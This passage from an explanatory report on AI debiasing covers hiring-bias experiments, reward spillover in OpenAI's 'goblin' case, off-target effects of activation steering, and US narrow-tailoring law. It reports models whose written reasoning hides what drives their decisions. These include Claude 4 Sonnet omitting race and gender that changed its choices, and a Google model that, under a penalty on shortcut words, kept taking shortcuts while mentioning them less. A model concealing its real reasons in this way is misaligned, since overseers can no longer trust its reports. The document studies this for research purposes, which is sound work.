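A debiasing instruction may even fail to reduce bias. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, asked two small models to decide on invented applications to 20 American universities and for 40 kinds of job. University applications listed a grade average and the numbers of campus clubs and strong recommendation letters. Job applications listed years of experience, a degree and the number of referrals. The only clue to race was the applicant's name.

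The researchers presented each set of qualifications under Asian, Black, Latino and white names and recorded each decision as 1 for yes or 0 for no. Their measure of bias is:

BiasScore = 100 × the average, over all sets of qualifications, of the standard deviation of the four decisions

The score is 0 if race never changes a decision. It reaches its maximum of 50 if the model always accepts two of the four applicants and rejects the other two.

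Without any debiasing instruction, Google's Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with white names and 49.75% of those with Black names. Nguyen and Tan then added one sentence to the end of the prompt:

| Sentence added to Gemma's prompt | Admissions BiasScore | Change in acceptance rate (points) | Hiring BiasScore | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.54 | – | 8.55 | – |
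| Do not discriminate | 19.60 | −25.19 | 20.34 | −20.31 |
| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 23.07 | −13.38 | 20.63 | −36.00 |
| It is very important that race and similar traits have no influence | 5.49 | −51.62 | 0.00 | −64.38 |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0.00 | −55.38 | 0.00 | −64.38 |

In admissions, the plain request not to discriminate raised the measured bias by 44.75%, and the version that mentioned the law raised it by 70.38%. Both requests more than doubled it in hiring. Gemma got its scores of zero by rejecting everyone, so they are not successes. When told not to discriminate in admissions, Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B cut its BiasScore from 14.20 to 0.87 by accepting nearly everyone.

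An audit needs to track the acceptance rate as well as the BiasScore, because the instructions with the best BiasScore made the models useless. But both models are tiny by current standards, and larger models usually follow instructions better.

Results from other experiments are mixed. *RupeeBias* (2026), which tests economic guidance for Indian users, found that a fairness instruction usually reduced bias in salary estimates but increased it for some models. Only the Chinese model GLM 5.1 also became more biased in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) tested 12 combinations of models and prompts for recommending items such as news. Telling the models to avoid bias improved fairness overall, but some recommendations favoured one group too much, for instance by offering news about women's empowerment. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that no prompt-based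 method worked consistently across models. One method led Llama 3 70B to rewrite the sentences it was given instead of answering the questions.

Asking a model to explain its decision can change the decision. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on 120 real résumés. To reduce gender bias, they tried asking for reasons and, separately, including a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither reduced bias reliably. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate, depending on the rest of the prompt.

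### Models that favour women and Black applicants

Gemma's preference for white applicants resembles human discrimination, but many larger models have the opposite bias. Gerszberg and colleagues found that models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Most of the models also suggested lower pay for women, though the average gap was under three cents on the dollar. A correction that only made the models less likely to hire women would not raise the pay they suggest for women.

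In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether anti-bias instructions prevent such preferences. They gave models résumés that were identical except for the names, and every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. In simple tests, where the prompt contained little information about the employer, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

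More realistic prompts brought the gaps back. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's name, location and a description of its company culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black over white applicants by 6% to 9%. Having the models reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates restored it. Across all models and prompts, differences in interview rates reached 12%, and every clear bias favoured Black and female applicants. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description had little effect.

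This did not show in the models' explanations. Karvonen and Marks studied 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and neither appeared in its reasoning. A developer who relied on the explanations would have missed the bias.

Because instructions had failed, the researchers edited the activations of the open models. The steering formula described earlier adds the same amount to every case, but their method moves every case to the same neutral point:

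h' = h − (m − b)u

Here u is a direction of length 1 that tracks race or gender, m is the position of the activations h along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If b is 0, applicants at −2 and +2 both move to 0, and one already at 0 stays there. This kept the gaps below 2.5% in every test, although scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. It reduced Gemma's admissions bias by more than half, but when they presented the applications as bulleted lists, the model rejected almost everyone.

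The preference for women also appears outside English. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale, a gap that would matter mainly between closely matched candidates. When told to disregard name and gender, the models still favored women by 0.137 points, which was not a statistically significant change.

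Removing the names eliminated the gap because the male and female versions were then identical. But real résumés contain other clues, and Karvonen and Marks found that models also favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges. Removing names can have side effects too. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced the name with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused 42% of their requests.

### Whether debiasing training is the cause

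A popular explanation is that developers trained their models to counter discrimination against women and minorities and overcorrected. Hoffstedde and colleagues consider this plausible but note that their experiment can't establish a cause. Karvonen and Marks's main comparison can't either. It shows that models had a preference even with anti-bias instructions, but it doesn't show whether those instructions or earlier training produced it.

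Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, provide the best evidence so far. They had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations, with 70,800 comparisons per model. The résumés stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Models that had gone through post-training (the fine-tuning and reward stages after the base stage) chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

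For comparison, the researchers cite a review of experiments that sent matched applications to human employers. In those experiments, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, disabled applicants received 41% fewer, and women had a 4% advantage. The models therefore reversed the racial gap, widened women's advantage and greatly reduced the penalty for disability.

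Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten post-trained models with their base versions to find out where these preferences came from. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the base models had hardly any preferences. Women's advantage, for example, rose from under 3% to over 13%.

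Qualifications also had little effect on the base models' outputs. Post-training increased the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%, so the demographic effects may have grown largely because the models learned to respond to résumés at all. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew modestly, and the disability penalty shrank.

The training data may explain the difference between groups. Wang, Shen and Thaler examined 110,295 safety examples used to post-train OLMo 3, the only model family they tested whose training data is fully open. Examples that advocated equality for disabled people were 34% less common than those about gender and 40% less common than those about race. If such examples make a model favour the groups they mention, disabled candidates would benefit least. Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3 wrote about more female protagonists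 after each later stage of training, which is consistent with this explanation.

The evidence that debiasing caused the preference for women and Black applicants is still circumstantial. The experiment compares models before and after all of post-training, which also teaches them to follow instructions, answer questions and refuse dangerous requests. Isolating the effect of debiasing would require training two copies of a model on data that differ only in the examples about fairness. The bias has been measured, but calling it overcorrection assumes that debiasing caused it, which nobody has shown.

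## How a correction spreads beyond its target

A correction can reach its goal and still have unintended effects on other behaviour. Training can cause these off-target effects because it alters weights that the model also uses for requests unlike the training examples. Activation steering can cause them because the activations it alters carry information about many behaviours.

### A reward that spread goblins

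ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, and one former option was called Nerdy. In its system prompt, OpenAI told the model to be a wise, playful mentor and to undercut pretension "through playful use of language". OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, which is training with a reward signal, to fit its models to this personality. The Nerdy reward unintentionally gave especially high scores to metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

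The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time. Both words became more common still with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

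A playful system prompt, rather than a fault in the training, might explain some of that difference. To check the training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same training task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common in answers with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. Suppose that goblins appear in 100 of every 10,000 Nerdy answers and 1 of every 10,000 others. If both rates triple, to 300 and 3, goblins are still far more common in Nerdy answers, but the habit has grown just as fast elsewhere. In ChatGPT, other responses outnumbered Nerdy ones by 39 to 1, so they accounted for a third of all the mentions despite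 their low rate.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model produces during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on the examples makes the model even more likely to use the word.

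The fourth step makes the habit harder to remove, because once the answers are in the fine-tuning data, a later model can learn the word from them even if the developer has deleted the original reward. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter that removed every example mentioning a creature would have removed good ones too.

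OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the habit at once in Codex, where OpenAI added an instruction to suppress talk of goblins. Users can remove this instruction, which reduces the mentions in Codex but doesn't change the model's weights.

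OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" that the habit spread from the Nerdy training, and this caution is reasonable. The habit rose in parallel with and without the prompt, which is persuasive, but another part of the training could have contributed. A stronger test would be to train two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, but OpenAI reports no such comparison. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

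### What the goblins have to do with bias

The Nerdy reward was meant to add a wanted style, not to reduce bias or another unwanted trait, so it wasn't a corrective intervention in the usual sense. The case still matters because developers can use the same kind of reward to reduce bias, and reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behavior will stay limited to the prompts used to train it.

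Suppose a developer rewards a model for treating men and women alike in questions about hiring. If many of the high-scoring answers say that the sexes don't differ, the model may start saying the same about military fitness standards, where it is false. The goblin case doesn't show how often fairness rewards spread in this way, but the unexplained increase in female protagonists during OLMo 3's training, described earlier, is a similar puzzle.

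Bias would also be harder to notice than an overused word like "goblin". A program can count an unusual word across millions of responses, and OpenAI's staff and users noticed this one without looking for it. No single response would reveal a new preference for one group of job applicants, so someone would have to compare the model's decisions on matched applications to find it.

Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on the results: words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention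 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who penalised biased reasoning might likewise get a model that no longer mentions an applicant's race but still uses it.

### Mapping the effects of steering

Steering can start this kind of feedback loop only if the developer trains a model on the steered outputs. Its off-target effects are also easier to study, because researchers can switch the steering on and off and compare the results. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for 67 behaviours, including using analogies, showing empathy, giving minimal answers and detecting harmful intent. It covers three open models: Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, Gemma 3 with 12 billion, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion.

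The researchers made a steering direction for each behaviour with the average-difference recipe described earlier, then tested whether it reliably changed that behaviour. Between 47 and 52 directions passed, depending on the model. The researchers kept the remaining behaviours in the experiment to check for off-target effects, since a behaviour that a developer can't steer deliberately may still change by accident.

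Strong steering can turn a model's output into nonsense, so Ong and colleagues first found the widest range of strengths at which steering along each direction still produced coherent text. They chose five strengths within that range and ran the model four times per prompt at each strength, using 96 prompts. The prompts included vague requests, coding tasks, questions about documents, complaints from upset users, creative writing and borderline harmful requests. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. The full experiment required about 128,000 answers from each model.

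The results form a cross-effect matrix, a table with one row for each steered behaviour and one column for each measured behaviour. Each entry is a slope:

M(i, j) = the average change in the score for behaviour j per unit of steering strength applied to behaviour i

The average is over all the prompts. Because the usable range of strengths differs between directions, the researchers convert each slope to a total change:

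Δ(i, j) = w(i) × M(i, j)

Here w(i) is the width of the usable range for behaviour i. Suppose a direction for brevity works at strengths from −0.05 to +0.05, so its range is 0.1 wide. If the empathy score falls by 3 points per unit of strength, the total change is 0.1 × (−3), or −0.3 points.

Ong and colleagues counted an effect only if it was consistent enough across prompts to be unlikely to arise by chance, with a correction for testing thousands of pairs. Off-target effects were common in every model:

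| Model | Behaviours steered | Share of pairs affected | Other behaviours affected, average per steered behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52 | 33% | 22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52 | 49% | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 50% | 33 |

Among the effects that passed the test, the typical change was small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. That is the change from the strongest steering against a behaviour to the strongest steering towards it, so a developer who steers an unsteered model in only one direction should expect roughly half as much. The largest effects were substantial, however. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards clearer explanations of policy raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points. By comparison, steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

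Some directions affected far more behaviours than others. On Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9. A developer therefore can't use the average across all directions to judge how far one correction will spread.

In all three models, a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Directions that increased initiative and detailed explanation usually made answers less concise, and vice versa. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern was not just a matter of word count. About half of the effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed this trade-off from the data.

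The matrix shows how readily steering spreads in small models, but none of the experiment's seven groups of behaviours is devoted to social bias. A developer would therefore still have to measure separately how a particular debiasing direction spreads.

### Why similar directions are a poor guide

Measuring a whole matrix takes a lot of computation, so researchers often compare the directions themselves, usually by cosine similarity. For two directions of length 1, this is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A value of 1 means the directions are identical, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. If a debiasing direction is at right angles to the direction for refusing harmful requests, a developer might conclude that the correction won't affect refusals.

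Cosine similarity is a poor predictor of steering's off-target effects. Ong and colleagues found that it explained at most 19% of the variation in those effects, and the best of several refined versions explained at most 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict how much steering changed refusals.

Part of the problem is that cosine similarity gives one number for each pair of behaviours, while the effect of steering can depend on which of the two is steered. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No symmetric measure can predict both effects correctly when they have opposite signs, as they did in 18% to 26% of pairs in which each behaviour affected the other.

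However, most mutual effects had matching signs, so reversals can't explain the whole failure. Behaviours also differ in how easily they change, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. The choice of measured behaviour explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of the effects, while the choice of steered behaviour explained only 5% to 15%.

Comparing directions only at the steered layer ignores how later layers transform the added direction before it affects the output. Two directions that look unrelated at the steered layer can become linked in those later layers.

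### Forecasting the effects

To predict off-target effects without steering the model, Ong and colleagues tried to account for that transformation. They used between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model and recorded the activations at the layer they planned to steer and at another layer four or five layers later. From these they estimated a map, W, that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. They also fitted a probe for each behaviour, a list of numbers that estimates the behaviour's score from the later activations. The forecast combines the two:

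forecast effect of i on j = (W v(i)) · r(j)

Here v(i) is the steering direction for behaviour i, and r(j) is the probe for behaviour j. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Steering i should increase j if the forecast is positive and reduce j if it is negative.

The forecast effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B can differ from that of steering B on A. In an invented example with two-number lists, let the directions for A and B be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let each behaviour's probe be the same as its direction. The cosine similarity of the directions is 0, which suggests no effect either way. Now suppose the map turns A's direction into (1, −2) and B's into (1, 1). The forecast effect of steering A on B is 1 × 0 + (−2) × 1 = −2, so steering A should suppress B. The forecast effect of steering B on A is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = +1, so steering B should encourage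 A.

Ong and colleagues tested the method on behaviours whose measured effects they had not used to make the forecasts. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It still got the direction wrong for between a fifth and a third of these effects.

The method was worse at predicting the size of effects. Ranking behaviours by how much they had changed under other steering directions identified the largest effects more accurately, but this requires earlier steering experiments. The main test also covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. The forecasts can help a developer decide what to test first, but a behaviour that the method doesn't flag may still change.

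Better probes would probably help most. When the researchers steered the models and gave the probes the real change in activations, the predictions improved only modestly and sometimes got slightly worse, so errors in the map can't be the main problem.

#### Trusting the AI judge

All these figures depend on the AI judge's scores. A second judge from another model family ranked a sample of answers in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. But both judges are language models, so they may share the same mistakes.

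The human check was weaker. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from a language model's draft ratings. The correlation with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviours reached the threshold of 0.70 the team had set in advance. Empathy and the detection of harmful intent passed easily, but initiative, the behaviour with the largest measured change, did not pass. It is therefore safer to conclude that steering has many off-target effects than to rely on the size of any one of them.

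### Steering compared with prompting

SteerScope, Yang and colleagues' October 2026 set of tests comparing 23 methods, suggests that steering usually doesn't control the intended behaviour much better than simpler methods do. No activation method beat a well-written instruction without doing more damage overall. Off-target effects might matter less if steering offered much better control.

Yang and colleagues drew 500 target concepts from a catalogue of features found in Gemma models. An AI judge, GPT-4o mini, scored how clearly each answer expressed the target concept, from 0 to 2. Other tests measured fluency, relevance to the user's request, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to attempts to bypass the model's safety training. To measure overall damage, they put eleven changes in these test results on a common scale and averaged them with equal weight.

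One of the strongest steering methods, A-PSR, learns its directions through training and adjusts its strength for each word or part of a word. On the larger of the two Gemma 2 models, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points, more than prompting did, but lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12. The conclusion against steering depends partly on weighting the measures equally. Some steering methods outperformed prompting on particular abilities, so a developer who cared mainly about one of those abilities might reasonably choose steering.

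Yang and colleagues also gave the models requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are the results for four of the methods on the smaller model, compared with the same model without any intervention. Both measures use the scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in target concept, English | Gain in target concept, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
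| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Average-difference steering | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The intended effects carried over to languages other than English, but the answers became less relevant. Of the 13 methods in the full comparison, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. A developer who tests a correction only in English could easily overestimate how narrow it is.

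Working an unrelated concept into an answer tends to pull it off topic, so some loss of relevance comes with the task. The written instruction had the same task and lost the least relevance. The adapter, a small trained add-on, lost almost three times as much in English, so it didn't avoid the problem.

Average-difference steering produced about a third of the intended effect that the instruction did, and more than twice the loss of relevance. Ong and colleagues used this method for their matrix, so some of the spread they found may come from its fairly crude way of choosing directions. Better methods, including those that act only on some requests, might cause less spread.

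Better steering directions may not entirely stop a correction from spreading. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved abilities it wasn't meant to affect, and that steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the improvement. If steering only added noise, either direction should harm those abilities. The result therefore suggests that the model represents some concepts in overlapping ways, so changing one also changes others.

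Both experiments used open models with at most 12 billion weights, much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the percentages may not carry over. Even in these experiments, results were inconsistent across model sizes, with the larger Gemma 3 having more off-target effects than the smaller one.

Prompting had fewer off-target effects in SteerScope, but it may not be the better choice for every bias. SteerScope targeted concepts that an instruction can name and an answer can visibly express. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, written instructions failed to correct the bias, but editing the activations worked.

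## What narrow tailoring and necessity require in law

Measuring a correction's off-target effects doesn't settle how many are acceptable. American judges face a similar problem when a government programme treats people differently by race to remedy earlier racial discrimination. Courts allow such a programme only if it closely fits that purpose and uses race no more than necessary. Lawyers call this requirement narrow tailoring.

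The constitutional rules described here limit governments. Other laws, covered later, apply to AI companies, but a developer could choose to borrow from the constitutional tests.

### Proving that there is something to correct

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws". When a government distributes benefits or burdens by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, even if the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. *The Constitution and Race-Conscious Government Action* (Anderson, 2023), a guide written for Congress, divides the test into two steps. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest, meaning an exceptionally important purpose, and that its measure is narrowly tailored to that purpose.

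Remedying discrimination can be a compelling interest, but a general belief that society has been unfair is not enough. The government must identify the discrimination and have a "strong basis in evidence" for concluding that a remedy is necessary. Courts generally consider only the evidence lawmakers had when they adopted the measure, not evidence gathered after someone sues.

Richmond, Virginia, failed at this step in *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring main contractors on city building projects to subcontract at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. The city called the rule remedial, but nobody at the public hearing presented direct evidence that the city had discriminated in awarding contracts. Its main statistic was that half of Richmond's residents were Black, while minority firms received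 under 1% of the city's main construction contracts. The Court considered this the wrong comparison because most residents are not qualified to run a construction project. The city needed to compare the contracts with the number of minority firms able to do the work, which it did not know.

The ruling did not forbid all racial preferences. In a passage reproduced by Open Casebook, the Court said a narrowly tailored preference might be necessary in an extreme case to break up deliberate exclusion. A city could also act if its spending supported discrimination by private contractors. That second option may now be narrower, because in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), discussed in the next section, the Court described the remedial interest as correcting specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute.

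North Carolina produced much better evidence than Richmond. In the Fourth Circuit's *H.B. Rowe Co. v. Tippett* (2010), the judges of that federal appeals court upheld part of a state programme that set goals for including minority-owned and women-owned firms in road-building subcontracts. Consultants hired by the state had compared each group's share of the money with its share of the available firms:

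disparity index = 100 × (share of subcontracting dollars won / share of available firms)

If a group owns 30% of the available firms and wins 15% of the money, its index is 50. Courts generally treat an index below 80 as a sign of discrimination. The consultants then tested whether each gap could easily be due to chance. At a confidence level of 95%, chance alone would produce a gap that large at most 5% of the time.

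| Owners | Share of money compared with share of firms | Confidence level | Ruling on including the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black Americans | Too low | 95% | Upheld |
| Native Americans | Too low | About 85% | Upheld |
| Hispanic Americans | Too low | About 60% | Struck down |
| Asian Americans | Too low | About 60% | Struck down |
| Women | Too high | 95% | Struck down, under a weaker test for sex |

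The size of the gap depended on how it was measured. H.B. Rowe, the company that sued, pointed out that Black-owned firms made up 16.45% of the available firms and 14.9% of those hired, a disparity index of 91. The state replied that the main contractors were meeting the goals by giving these firms low-value work, so the gap appeared in dollars but hardly in the number of firms.

The evidence requirement is also easier to meet for larger groups. Only 9 of the 1,708 available firms had Hispanic American owners and 7 had Asian American owners, and with so few firms a statistical test might miss even serious discrimination. The court acknowledged this but still held that the state hadn't proved its case for either group. An AI developer who demanded the same kind of proof before every correction would have similar difficulty with groups that rarely appear in its tests.

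The Fourth Circuit requires statistics to be supported by accounts from people in the industry, and more than half of the Black business owners surveyed said that an informal network of contractors had shut them out. Once a state has produced such evidence, a challenger must answer it with specific, credible evidence, not just speculation that the study might be flawed.

#### What happened when the programme stopped

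North Carolina suspended its programme from September 1991 to April 1993 because of an earlier lawsuit. Between 1991 and 1992, the money going to minority-owned and women-owned subcontractors fell by 37.7%. The majority in *H.B. Rowe* thought this fall supported an inference that discrimination had played some part.

Judge Paul Niemeyer, who agreed with the outcome but not all of the reasoning, saw two possible explanations for the drop. The programme might have been holding back discrimination, which returned when the programme stopped. Or the market might have been fair all along, and the firms had lost an unfair advantage. Nobody had measured the market before the programme began, so nobody could tell from the drop which explanation was right.

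His objection also applies to AI. If a hiring model selects fewer women after its developer removes a correction, the old bias may have returned, or the correction may have been favouring women. To tell which, the developer needs a standard of fairness that doesn't depend on either version of the model, such as whether equally qualified men and women get the same decision.

### Necessity and the alternatives

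After deciding that a government has a good reason to act, a court examines how closely the measure fits that reason. Most courts begin with the factors in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Paradise* (1987): whether the measure is necessary and whether alternatives might work, how flexible it is, how long it lasts (covered in the next section), how its numerical goals relate to the relevant labour market, and how it affects other people. Courts weigh these factors together, and a measure doesn't have to do well on every one.

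The case concerned Alabama's state police, which in 37 years had never employed a Black trooper. In 1972 a federal judge ordered it to hire one Black trooper for each white one, but by late 1978 none of the 232 troopers ranked corporal or above was Black. The department promised in 1979 to create a fair promotion procedure within a year. By 1983 it still had no such procedure, and the court ordered it to promote equal numbers of Black and white troopers until it created one. The Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four. The main opinion is called a plurality opinion because only four justices, less than a majority of the Court, signed it.

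The plurality considered several milder options. The department had offered to promote 4 Black and 11 white troopers while it worked on a procedure, but it had been making similar promises for years. The federal government suggested heavy fines, but earlier orders to pay the other side's legal costs had not stopped the delays, and fines would not have helped troopers who had already missed promotions.

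In the 1970s, two court orders allowed an unusually direct comparison because they covered Alabama agencies that recruited from the same pool of Black applicants. The agency under a hiring quota hired substantial numbers of Black applicants, while progress was slow or nonexistent under the order that only prohibited discrimination. An AI developer could make the same comparison by running a strong correction and a mild one on the same requests.

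In *H.B. Rowe*, the Fourth Circuit required governments to give serious, good-faith consideration to workable alternatives that didn't use race, but not to try every conceivable one. North Carolina had already let officials waive licensing and insurance-like bonding requirements for small firms on contracts of up to $500,000. It also paid for help with bookkeeping, marketing and bidding. Large gaps remained, so the court accepted that the state needed to do more.

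The federal government lost on this factor in a dispute over pandemic relief. In 2021 Congress set aside nearly $29 billion for struggling restaurants. For the first 21 days, officials were to prioritize restaurants at least 51% owned by women, veterans or people they classed as socially and economically disadvantaged. They presumed that members of several racial groups were disadvantaged. Antonio Vitolo, a white restaurant owner in Tennessee, sued. In *Vitolo, et al. v. Guzman*, a Sixth Circuit panel voted 2-1 to bar the government from using race or sex when it processed his application.

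The majority thought there were obvious alternatives, such as giving priority to owners who had been unable to get credit or to small businesses that had not yet received relief (ABA Journal, *US can't consider race or sex in distributing pandemic funds to restaurants*). Either rule would have addressed the hardship directly instead of using race to predict it. The evidence never received a full trial, because the ruling was an emergency order and the parties agreed to dismiss the case three months later (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Vitolo v. Guzman*).

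### Flexibility and waivers

A flexible measure has exceptions for cases where applying it would make no sense. Alabama's promotion order applied only when the police needed to promote someone and a qualified Black candidate was available. When no Black trooper qualified for promotion to lieutenant or captain, the court let the department promote only white troopers to those ranks.

North Carolina's goals were even looser. A contractor who missed one could still win the work by showing a good-faith effort to find minority-owned subcontractors, and the state rejected only 13 of 878 such claims, or 1.5%. Contractors who exceeded a goal could count the surplus towards later projects for two years. Niemeyer thought this looseness gave officials too much discretion and hardly any standards. His complaint suggests that exceptions narrow a measure only if someone defines when they apply.

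Richmond's rule also let a contractor ask for a waiver if no minority-owned firm was available, but the Court still struck the rule down. The Court objected that the city never checked whether a firm benefiting from the rule had itself suffered discrimination. The waiver excused contractors who couldn't comply, but it didn't direct the remedy towards the people who had been wronged.

A gate in an AI system serves a similar purpose to a waiver and can have the same weakness. The DALL·E 3 gate described earlier exempted requests that specified people's appearance, but added variety can also be wrong for requests that don't specify it.

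### Numbers tied to the right population

Setting a numerical goal requires choosing a comparison population. Alabama's goal was for 25% of the troopers in each rank to be Black, because Black workers made up 25% of the relevant labour market. The federal government argued that a 50% promotion rate was unrelated to that figure. The plurality answered that the 50% rate only determined how quickly the 25% goal would be reached.

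Suppose a rank has 100 officers, all white, and every newly promoted officer replaces a white one. If 25% of promotions go to Black officers, the rank reaches 25% only after 100 promotions. At 50%, it reaches that share after 50 promotions. A faster rate makes sense when a department has delayed for years, but it would overshoot the target if it continued. The Alabama order therefore ended for each rank once it reached 25%, or earlier if the department adopted a fair procedure. Justice O'Connor, who dissented, thought the promotion rate should not exceed the group's share of the workforce.

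North Carolina set a separate minority-participation goal for each road project. Officials listed the types of work involved, then searched a database for minority-owned firms in the area that could do it. They set the goal at zero on about 10% of projects between July 2002 and February 2004. The Fourth Circuit treated these zeros as evidence that the state was responding to local conditions and not imposing a fixed quota.

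Richmond applied its 30% figure to every contract, regardless of the type of work or how few minority firms did it. The Court rejected the assumption behind such a figure that people of every race will enter each trade in proportion to their share of the population.

The dispute over pictures of chief executives, described earlier, involves the same choice. For jobs and contracts, the law favours a comparison with the qualified pool because it aims to undo exclusion from a particular market, but that reason doesn't determine what a picture should show.

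### Burdens on other people

A remedy can be unfair to people who did nothing wrong. Courts accept some of this unfairness, but they consider how much each person loses and whether the loss is permanent.

The plurality in *Paradise* found the burden on white troopers acceptable. Nobody lost a job, and troopers who missed a promotion could compete for the next one. The district court had applied the order to only one round of promotions, in which eight of the sixteen new corporals were white. Layoffs would have been more serious, because they put the whole burden on a few people and disrupt their lives.

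The restaurant fund was harder to defend because the money could run out. According to Anderson, the Sixth Circuit stressed that many restaurants at the back of the queue would probably never be paid. Owners outside the groups presumed to be disadvantaged could get priority by submitting evidence of their own disadvantage, but the majority thought this would take too long to help them.

Judge Bernice Bouie Donald dissented. Law360's *6th Circ. Blocks SBA's COVID-19 Loan Priority For Minorities* reports that she called the fund a carefully targeted response to an extraordinary pandemic and emphasised that the priority period lasted only 21 days. But a short measure can still do lasting harm if it distributes something that won't be available later. Her stronger argument was that the pandemic had worsened existing racial disparities, which a neutral queue might have left in place.

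### Measures that cover too much or too little

A measure is over-inclusive if it acts on cases that aren't part of the problem and under-inclusive if it misses cases that are. The Sixth Circuit considered the restaurant priority both. The priority presumed that very large groups were disadvantaged, without enough evidence that each had suffered relevant discrimination. It left out people from Afghan, Iranian and Tunisian backgrounds, with no explanation of why their position was different.

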